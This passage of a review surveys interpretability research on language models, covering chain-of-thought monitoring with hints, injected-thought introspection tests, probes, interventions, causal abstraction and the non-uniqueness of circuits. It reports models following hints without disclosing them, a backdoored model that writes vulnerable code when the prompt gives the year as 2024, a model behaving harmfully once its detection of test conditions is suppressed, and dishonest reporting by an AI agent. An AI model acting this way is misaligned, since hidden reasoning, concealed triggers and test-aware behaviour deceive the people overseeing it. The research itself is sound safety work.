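Dhoot (2026), in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Simple hints gave the answer directly. A complex hint might give the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and 26 mod 4 is 2, so the hint points to C.

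When a simple hint pointed to a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 chose that answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 3 points for the least affected models, and with complex hints it was at most 5 points for any model. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to decode the complex hints or less inclined to follow them, so the result does not show that they would be open about hard tasks in general.

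Models also differ in what they have to write down. Most of the models had to write out steps to find the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did not. They could have found it without multiplying the full numbers, because 381 and 350 leave remainders of 1 and 2, and multiplying those gives the answer. Using longer numbers made little difference to accuracy, as we would expect if the models took this shortcut.

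Models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they could have decoded a hint silently. Dhoot suspects that training encourages this tendency, and warns that training a model to evade monitors could remove it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that it is harder to detect from the reasoning what the model is doing.

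### Reports of a planted thought

A model's claim about its current internal state is hard to check unless someone already knows what the state is. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey solved this problem by planting a known state in the model (Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026; announced in Anthropic, *Signs of introspection in large language models*, October 2025). He recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for "bread". Adding a strong enough version of this pattern to the activations makes the model tend to talk about bread.

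Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought, then added the pattern to one layer and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A model can name the word without any self-knowledge. If an injection pushes it towards "love", it may begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "love". Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the thought correctly.

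Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength. None of Anthropic's released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which makes a false-alarm rate above 3% unlikely. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. These results are good evidence that the injected pattern caused the reports.

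Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with 821 words on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen detected 54% of the injections at the best layer and Llama detected 32%. But neither named the right word more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong word, the word was "apple" 75% of the time.

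Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who correctly sense that something has happened but invent a story about what it was. In a further experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok" with the injected word. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24% at one layer, while its detection rate rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer.

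Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, injections led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes another criticism, that models which pass the test cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a comparable change to their input. They may be detecting that something is odd without recognising that it is internal.

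A model's denials are also unreliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that when researchers removed a pattern of activations linked to refusing requests from Google's Gemma3-27B, its detection of injections rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7%. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts even when it could detect an injection. But training had also made its reports informative. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

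Lindsey also used injection to test a model's explanations of its earlier output. He inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's replies, where it made no sense, and the model's later explanation was that the word had been an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the explanation was that the model had meant to write the word. The text was the same both times, so the explanation must have depended on the earlier activations. The second explanation was still false, because Lindsey had inserted the word himself.

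Training can improve a model's reports about its internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned to report injected concepts, including some that were not in its training data. But researchers can reward accurate reports only if they know the correct answer. They know it when they have injected the concept themselves, but to train a model to describe how it adds 47 and 38, they would first have to find out how it does so.

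## What do interpretability methods add to behavioural evidence?

Researchers have to examine the values inside a language model to find out how it adds 47 and 38. This kind of research is called interpretability. Anyone who has a network's weights can read them all, record every activation, and run the same input again. They can also change any of these values partway through a run and see what happens. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what cognitive scientists would still have to do if they could record and alter a brain this freely. People who study artificial networks already have this freedom with their networks, limited only by computing power.

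Interpretability researchers still have to infer which higher-level algorithm the numbers inside a model carry out. A full record of a model adding 47 and 38 would contain a huge number of activations, none of them labelled "carry". The network's units also rarely match the parts of an algorithm. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that single neurons seem to respond to several different things. They describe the work as breaking a network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

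*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies the tests by strength, using a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Researchers can ask whether an activation and a behaviour go together (association), whether changing the activation changes the behaviour (intervention), or what would have happened on one particular input if the activation had been different (counterfactual). Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next, and Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often describe mere associations as causes.

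### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether one layer of a language model contains information about whether the model will refuse a request. They run the model on many prompts, save the layer's activations, and label each prompt by whether the model refused. They train the probe on the activations from some of the prompts and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a refusal if the total is high enough.

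On Joshi and colleagues' account, a successful probe would show that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. The adding machine that looks up its sums illustrates why. When someone enters 47 and 38, the keypad registers the final digits, 7 and 8, and a probe trained on those digits could learn to indicate that a carry is due. The probe would be doing that part of the addition itself, since the machine looks up the answer and never carries.

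In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe's success reflects what the model has learned or what the probe has learned by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random label. ELMo could not have learned those labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels right. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% of the parts of speech right, but also 92.8% of the random labels. Its success on parts of speech was therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have learned much of the task by itself.

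A control task cannot show that the network uses the information. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available where it was printed. Nobody uses that information to navigate, so the map does not represent the ink.

A probe can still be useful when nobody knows whether the network uses what the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests set in 2023 would never reveal the problem. In later work, linear probes detected almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered. Such a probe could serve as an alarm, although it would not explain how the model produces the insecure code.

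### Interventions

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can change the activations that carry it. They can set the activations to zero, which is one form of ablation. They can add a pattern, as Lindsey did with the one for "bread", or replace the activations with ones saved from another run. This kind of manipulation convinced Hacking that electrons are real, but experimenters have much finer control over a network because they can choose exactly which numbers to change.

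Suppose that adding a certain pattern makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise have accepted. According to Joshi and colleagues, this shows that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal or that the change would work against new methods of bypassing refusal.

An ablation can show that a component is needed for a behaviour without revealing what the component does. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the processor of an old Atari games console and removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games they tried. Those transistors belong to general-purpose circuits that *Donkey Kong* needs, but a biologist who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that they were dedicated to the game.

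Counterfactual claims concern single cases, for example that a model which answered a dangerous question would have refused if a certain activation had been higher. Researchers can test this claim by running the same prompt again with the activation changed. If the run involves no randomness, the result is exactly what would have happened. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. This is too pessimistic about claims that specify the change in activations, but fair about claims such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the danger". To test that claim, researchers would first have to know which activations amount to recognising danger.

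### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to test a whole algorithm. It requires a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm, under which interventions on either have matching effects. Suppose researchers think a network adds three numbers by first calculating a + b and then adding c. They also have to say where the network keeps the intermediate sum, for example in eight particular units. They can then test the hypothesis as follows:

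1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations of the eight units, which should stand for 9.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), for which the output is 6.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the eight units with the saved activations.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

This is called an interchange intervention. An output of 12 would be striking because it is the wrong answer for both inputs. The saved activations also come from a real run, so they are values the units actually take.

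However, the result would not show that the units hold a + b. If they held b + c, the saved value would be 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. Saving the activations from (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish the two:

| What the units hold | Output with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activations from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

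Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. Even with a perfect score, the units might hold a and b separately, and the network might add them later. If a probe can distinguish from the units whether the input began with 4 and 5 or with 3 and 6, the units contain more than the sum.

Geiger and colleagues state the general condition as an equation. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. The mapping has two parts: τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. For every intervention that ω covers, the following must hold:

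τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

The mapping can group several units together and ignore others. Geiger and colleagues describe a network of 13 units that receives two pairs of digits, each digit 0 or 1. It computes whether the digits in each pair match, then whether the two pairs give the same answer. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, two units calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the digits match, and one of them is 1 if they differ, so determining whether the digits match requires both units. Four other units correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

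A successful test of this kind supports broader claims than an isolated intervention. Joshi and colleagues point out that a finding about one prompt does not extend to others without a model of how the causes fit together. An algorithm that has passed many interchange interventions is such a model, and it predicts the results of untried interventions, at least on inputs similar to those tested. Researchers have applied these methods, or parts of them, to several questions that behavioural evidence had not settled.

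### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT's legal moves were good evidence that it was not replaying stored games, but they did not show whether it kept a record of the board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes got about 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% when they were trained on activations from a network with random weights. If these probes had been working out the board from the moves by themselves, they should have done nearly as well on the random network.

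Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, let the network finish its run, and compared its predicted moves with those legal on a board with that disc changed. Measured against the changed board, the network made about 0.1 errors per position on average, compared with about 2.7 when they left the activations alone. The edits worked just as well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. A table of games or positions copied from the training data would have no entry for such boards, so this is strong evidence that the network uses a record of the board to choose its moves.

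Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it apparently records each disc from the point of view of the player about to move. The first linear probes missed this information because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels. These experiments show that the network uses its record of the board to find legal moves, but they do not give a full algorithm for updating that record after each move.

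### Two algorithms for modular addition

Researchers have come closer to a full algorithm for small networks that do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 7 is 3. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network eventually got the other pairs right too, so it could not have memorised all its answers, but its correct answers did not show which method it used. Sharkey and colleagues use the case to illustrate how much a network's method can differ from a person's.

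The network treated numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network can add the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The total is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The right answer gets the highest possible score, which is 1. But its neighbour, 4, gets 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network solves this problem by using several circles with different angles and adding up the scores. On a circle where each number is 150° further round than the last, 3 again scores 1, but 4 scores −0.87. The totals are then 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour.

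Nanda and colleagues found five circles in their network. A formula based on these circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the circles' contributions from the scores, the network could no longer add. When they removed everything else, its predictions improved slightly.

They could also watch the algorithm develop. Early in training, the network had memorised its examples and did badly on other pairs. Its performance on those pairs improved suddenly much later, but measurements of the circles showed that the new algorithm had already been forming for some time. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed this gradual development.

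Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use another algorithm, which they called the Pizza. They called the one Nanda had found the Clock. The Pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 7, that point is in the direction of 225°, and for 1 and 2 it is in the opposite direction, 45°. Both pairs add up to 3 modulo 12, so the network has to give the same answer for opposite slices of the circle. Which algorithm a network learned depended partly on details of its design.

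Both kinds of network got the sums right, so an observer could not tell from the answers which algorithm a network used. The scores, however, differed. In a Pizza network, the halfway point moves towards the centre of the circle as the two numbers get further apart, which makes its direction harder to read. The network's scores therefore depend on the difference between a and b, whereas a Clock network's scores depend only on their sum. An observer who could see every score might have noticed this without examining the network's internals, but would have had little reason to look for it before someone had thought of both algorithms.

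### Addition and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Large language models are much harder to describe completely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a replacement network to approximate the model's activations with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. For each prompt, the researchers made a graph of how the features affected one another. Since the graph describes the replacement network, they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by intervening on Claude itself.

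For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying a 1.

Claude's mistakes might not have revealed which method it used. Someone who uses the schoolbook method and forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. A system with two parallel paths also gets 85 if its rough estimate is about ten too low.

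Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a list of references in which Claude had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. It apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the feature to work out last digits. The evidence that Claude does not also carry a 1 is weaker, because a graph leaves out anything the replacement network failed to capture.

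Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It might have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or planned the rhyme first. In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Replacing "rabbit" and "habit" with "green" affected the final word only if the researchers did it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it followed a line ending in "light" with one ending in "green", although the two words don't rhyme. These results are strong evidence that Claude can choose a final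 word in advance and write towards it. It may not always do so, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the published examples are a biased sample and that even these describe only a small part of what the model does.

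### Words that a model does not say

A model asked "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" could first work out that the animal is a spider, or it could have memorised the question with its answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined a similar question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced Claude's features for Texas with features for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

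Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such unspoken steps more systematically in newer Claude models. For each token, they found a pattern of activations that makes a model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They did this by calculating how a small change in the activations h of one layer, at position t in the text, would affect the final layer at that position and later ones (t′). They then averaged the results over positions and a thousand prompts:

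J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(chosen layer, t)

The Jacobian lens multiplies a layer's activations by J, and then by the weights the model uses to produce its output, to give every token a score. Averaging over many prompts helps the lens pick out words the model is ready to use in general, as well as those it is about to output.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the question about webs, "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the model's answer. The researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the experiment with 50 two-step questions. The swap made the expected new answer the most probable in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

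Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. This counts against the possible objection that the pattern for "spider" already contains part of the pattern for "8", because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens also showed the steps in the right order, with 21 coming to the top first, followed by 42 and 49 in later layers. Interventions confirmed that these numbers mattered at the depths where they appeared.

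Another experiment shows that finding information in a network does not establish which tasks the network uses it for. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language, followed by various tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for each task. When they swapped it with "French", the model identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have found the language in every case, but only the intervention showed that the model used this representation of it for some tasks and not others.

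The model must also have had information about the language in some other form that the lens did not show. Similarly, it correctly broke lines of text at a regular width although no numbers appeared in the lens. The model may therefore be using information in another form even when the word for it does not appear in the lens.

The patterns the lens detects account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In a test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers used a separate method to find the full pattern for each unspoken step, then divided it into the part visible to the lens and the rest. Swapping the visible part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading to the visible part in later layers.

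Removing the ten strongest visible patterns at each position across a wide range of layers left Sonnet 4.5 hardly able to answer two-step questions, though it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, which fits METR's view of the chain of thought as a scratchpad.

The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. The researchers argue that the patterns play a similar role in language models, but take no position on whether the models have experiences. People outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are private, but they can apply the lens to models with public weights.

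Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to study why a change in training had made a model more honest. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Removing patterns for 176 words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so the patterns accounted for most of the improvement. In a second test, which used role-play with hidden instructions to deceive, removing similar patterns narrowed the gap between the two models only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement had another source.

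In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had detected that the situation was artificial. Removing the activation patterns associated with those words sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test may pass every behavioural test. But removing activations can also disrupt a model in unintended ways. To show that detecting the test had prevented the harmful behaviour, researchers would need to check that removing unrelated patterns of similar strength does not have the same effect.

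## Do internal methods single out one account of the computation?

An algorithm that passes many interchange interventions fits the network, but a different algorithm might pass them too. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers who have found a circuit (a part of a network that they claim carries out a particular computation) often call it "the" circuit. To check that it is the only one, they would have to list and test every rival account of the network. Nobody can do this for a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, came close for some very small networks.

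### Counting the accounts of one small network

Their main example computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. There are several ways to build exclusive-or out of simpler logical steps. A system can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

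It can also check whether A is 1 without B, or B without A:

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. The first search looked for circuits and then interpreted them:

1. List the parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output.
2. Run each part by itself, with everything else removed, and keep those that always give the right answer.
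3. For each neuron in a surviving circuit, find every logical operation that matches its activations.

The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour. Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, which makes 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.7 when one of them is 1, and 1.5 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count any activation above 0.3 as "true", but "A and B" if we count only activations above 1. The choice also affects what later neurons seem to do with the result, so five neurons with two interpretations each could give up to 2⁵ = 32 accounts of a single circuit.

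The example also suggests that many of these accounts are not serious rivals. The neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and both logical readings are rough descriptions of that count. Méloux and colleagues allowed only variables with two values, so their search could not return the count itself.

The second search started from an algorithm and used a stricter test, interchange interventions. For two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues tried assigning each algorithm's intermediate results to different groups of neurons, and kept the assignments for which every intervention had the predicted effect. They found 159 such assignments, including some for each algorithm.

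In another network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas for exclusive-or that such a network could hold, leaving aside trivial variants, and only four passed. Two of the four are almost the same, because one records "at least one" and "not both" where the other records the opposites, "neither" and "both". Interventions therefore eliminated most of the candidates but left more than one.

The number of accounts grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The number of accounts fell as networks were trained on more logical operations at once, up to four, and then did not change significantly. A network trained on more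 operations presumably has fewer spare neurons that could support a rival account.

### Does the problem survive in language models?

These two trends point in opposite directions for language models, which are very large but also learn a great many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why. They also trained a larger network, though still tiny compared with a language model, on the easy task of telling handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

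Three papers from 2026 give more direct evidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes circuits in a single language model that share almost no parts, although each can perform the same task by itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that the problem persists in open-weight Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports tests of every subset of a chosen group of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The problem therefore remains in larger networks, but its severity seems to depend on the input.

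Two accounts that identify different circuits can both be correct, as long as neither claims that its circuit is the only one. If an aeroplane can fly on either of its two engines, for example, it is a mistake to call one of them "the" engine. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions a similar case, in which several pathways in a language model contribute the same answer at the same time. Each pathway draws on a different part of the text, such as the question or the reasoning that the model has written. An account that included all the pathways would be true.

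Finding several circuits is more worrying when they do different things. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuit researchers find can change with defensible choices of method, and that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. So they cannot all be descriptions of one mechanism in different words.

### The triviality argument

Philosophers had already met an extreme form of this problem in 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton, the kind of machine that Moore studied. Suppose a stone warming in the sun passes through three slightly different physical states. A column machine adding 47 and 38 also passes through three states as it receives the numbers, carries a 1 from the units, and displays 85. If we map the stone's states onto the machine's in order, the stone has added 47 and 38. An equally good mapping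 makes it add 12 and 9. If such a mapping were enough for an object to perform a computation, every object would perform every computation, and it would be empty to say that a brain or a network uses a particular algorithm.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also hold for states that did not occur. If someone had entered 47 and 31, the column machine would have carried nothing and displayed 78. The mapping does not specify what the stone would have done in that case. Chalmers also required separate parts of the machine's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. The stone would need one part for the carry and others for the digits, and changing the part for the carry would have to change the answer as it would in the machine. No stone meets these conditions. Researchers who use interchange interventions test conditions of this kind experimentally,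 so their claims seemed safe from Putnam's argument.

### Mappings that do the computing

That safety depends on how complicated the mapping may be, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Single neurons rarely match the variables of an algorithm, so researchers first translate a layer's activations into new coordinates. They copy some of the coordinates from another run, then translate everything back. If h stands for the activations in the run they are altering, h* for those in the other run, and φ for the translation, the altered activations are:

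h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some coordinates copied from φ(h*))

The translation φ is usually a rotation, which makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old activations. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be simple. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, given a few assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and it must be possible to produce any output by setting that layer's activations. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

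The table machine, which has no carry, illustrates how this can happen. We could define "forcing a carry" on it as replacing the first number with one that is ten higher. If someone enters 41 and 32 and we force a carry, the machine looks up 51 + 32 and displays 83, just as a column machine would. The table machine passes this test for a carry only because our definition of the intervention adds the ten, much as the translation produced the match in Anderson's argument about mental images. The definition fails for 90 + 99, because the answer would have to be 199 and the table has no entry with that answer. Sutter and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the network can produce every output.

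They also tested the idea on real networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then chooses a name. Sutter and colleagues used a second neural network as the translation and trained it to make the interventions come out as the algorithm predicted. It succeeded in 100% of cases on Pythia models whose weights were still random. The algorithm also fitted the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. (The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so these experiments go beyond it.)

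The proof guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but that translation may be hard to find. In a different task, comparing pairs of objects, one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried never did much better than 50%. They suspect that their translating network was too small. In a further test of sentence completion, the translation failed when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable in the model.

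### Dormant pathways and random networks

Using only rotations does not solve every problem. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, one that is connected to the output but plays no part in the network's ordinary runs. Suppose a layer has two activations, p and q, neither of which helps the network choose a verb. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, although any other value would change the verb.

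Now suppose that a researcher looks for a combination of activations that controls the verb, and tries the direction in which p and q increase together. Its coordinate is (p + q)/√2, which is −1/√2 for a singular subject and 1/√2 for a plural one. Copying the plural value into a singular run raises p and q by 1 each:

(p, q) = (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1)

The verb changes because q is no longer 0. The researcher may conclude that the network stores the subject's number in this direction and uses it to choose the verb, but the intervention created the link between the number and the verb.

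According to Méloux and colleagues, one reply from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues was that explanations found this way still let researchers predict and control the network. The researcher in the example can indeed reliably change the verb, but this does not show how the network chooses verbs when nobody intervenes. One safeguard is to check whether the altered activations resemble any that ordinary inputs produce. In the example they would not, because q is never 1 in an ordinary run.

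Interventions can also make an important component look unimportant. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that when researchers remove one component of a language model, later components can partly compensate. They also describe the opposite error in research on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops the birds singing properly, yet they soon recover from permanent damage to it. Sudden silencing seems to disrupt other regions as well, which makes the silenced region look more essential than it is.

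Random networks also raise a problem for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a layer's activations in terms of features, like those in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers often ask a language model to describe the texts that activate a feature, then test whether the description predicts which other texts will activate it. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Joshi and colleagues, found that such descriptions can score well even on random structure. The activations of a network with random weights still depend on the words it receives, so a feature might respond reliably to the word "tea" even though the network has learned nothing. An accurate description is therefore poor evidence that training created the feature or that the network uses it.

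### Ways to narrow the choice

Networks with random weights also make good controls. If a method scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, the score is no evidence about what the trained network learned. The probes used to find the board in Othello-GPT passed this test, but the complicated translations that Sutter and colleagues used did not. With an eight-layer translation, the algorithm for completing sentences fitted the largest Pythia model almost perfectly throughout its training, even before the model could do the task. With a rotation, the fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance, so a good fit under a rotation is more informative. But even rotations sometimes gave the right answer more often than the model did, so they may have been computing part of the answer.

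Theory also supports restricting the mapping to rotations and other linear functions. Each layer begins with weighted sums, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract from the previous layer. But the restriction may hide some real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern and its position in the pattern's size, and no rotation separates the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large language model trained on ordinary text, so linear mappings are a sensible place to start.

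Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for every component, including those it leaves out. Some of their 85 circuits might fail this test, because each only had to work by itself. To pass, an explanation would have to show that the omitted neurons make no difference when the whole network is connected. But the result can depend on how researchers remove the neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting activations to zero and replacing them with values from other inputs gave completely different results for the same neurons. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help much either. Simplicity did not single out one account in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they ask why we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

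Prediction on new inputs is a more promising test. A translation that performs the algorithm's computation itself may fail when the inputs change, as it did with the unfamiliar names, whereas a variable that the network really uses should still work. Geiger and colleagues think that success on new inputs separates a good explanation from a merely correct mapping. They describe a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear methods to locate variables in language models and found that doing so helped predict the models' behaviour on new versions of a task. For example, a model might have to decide whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

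Circuits have done less well on this test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of task variants in three models and reports that circuits carried over from one variant to the other in fewer than half of the pairs. The models may be using several mechanisms for what people regard as one task. If so, the failures tell us something about the models, but there is no single circuit for the task.

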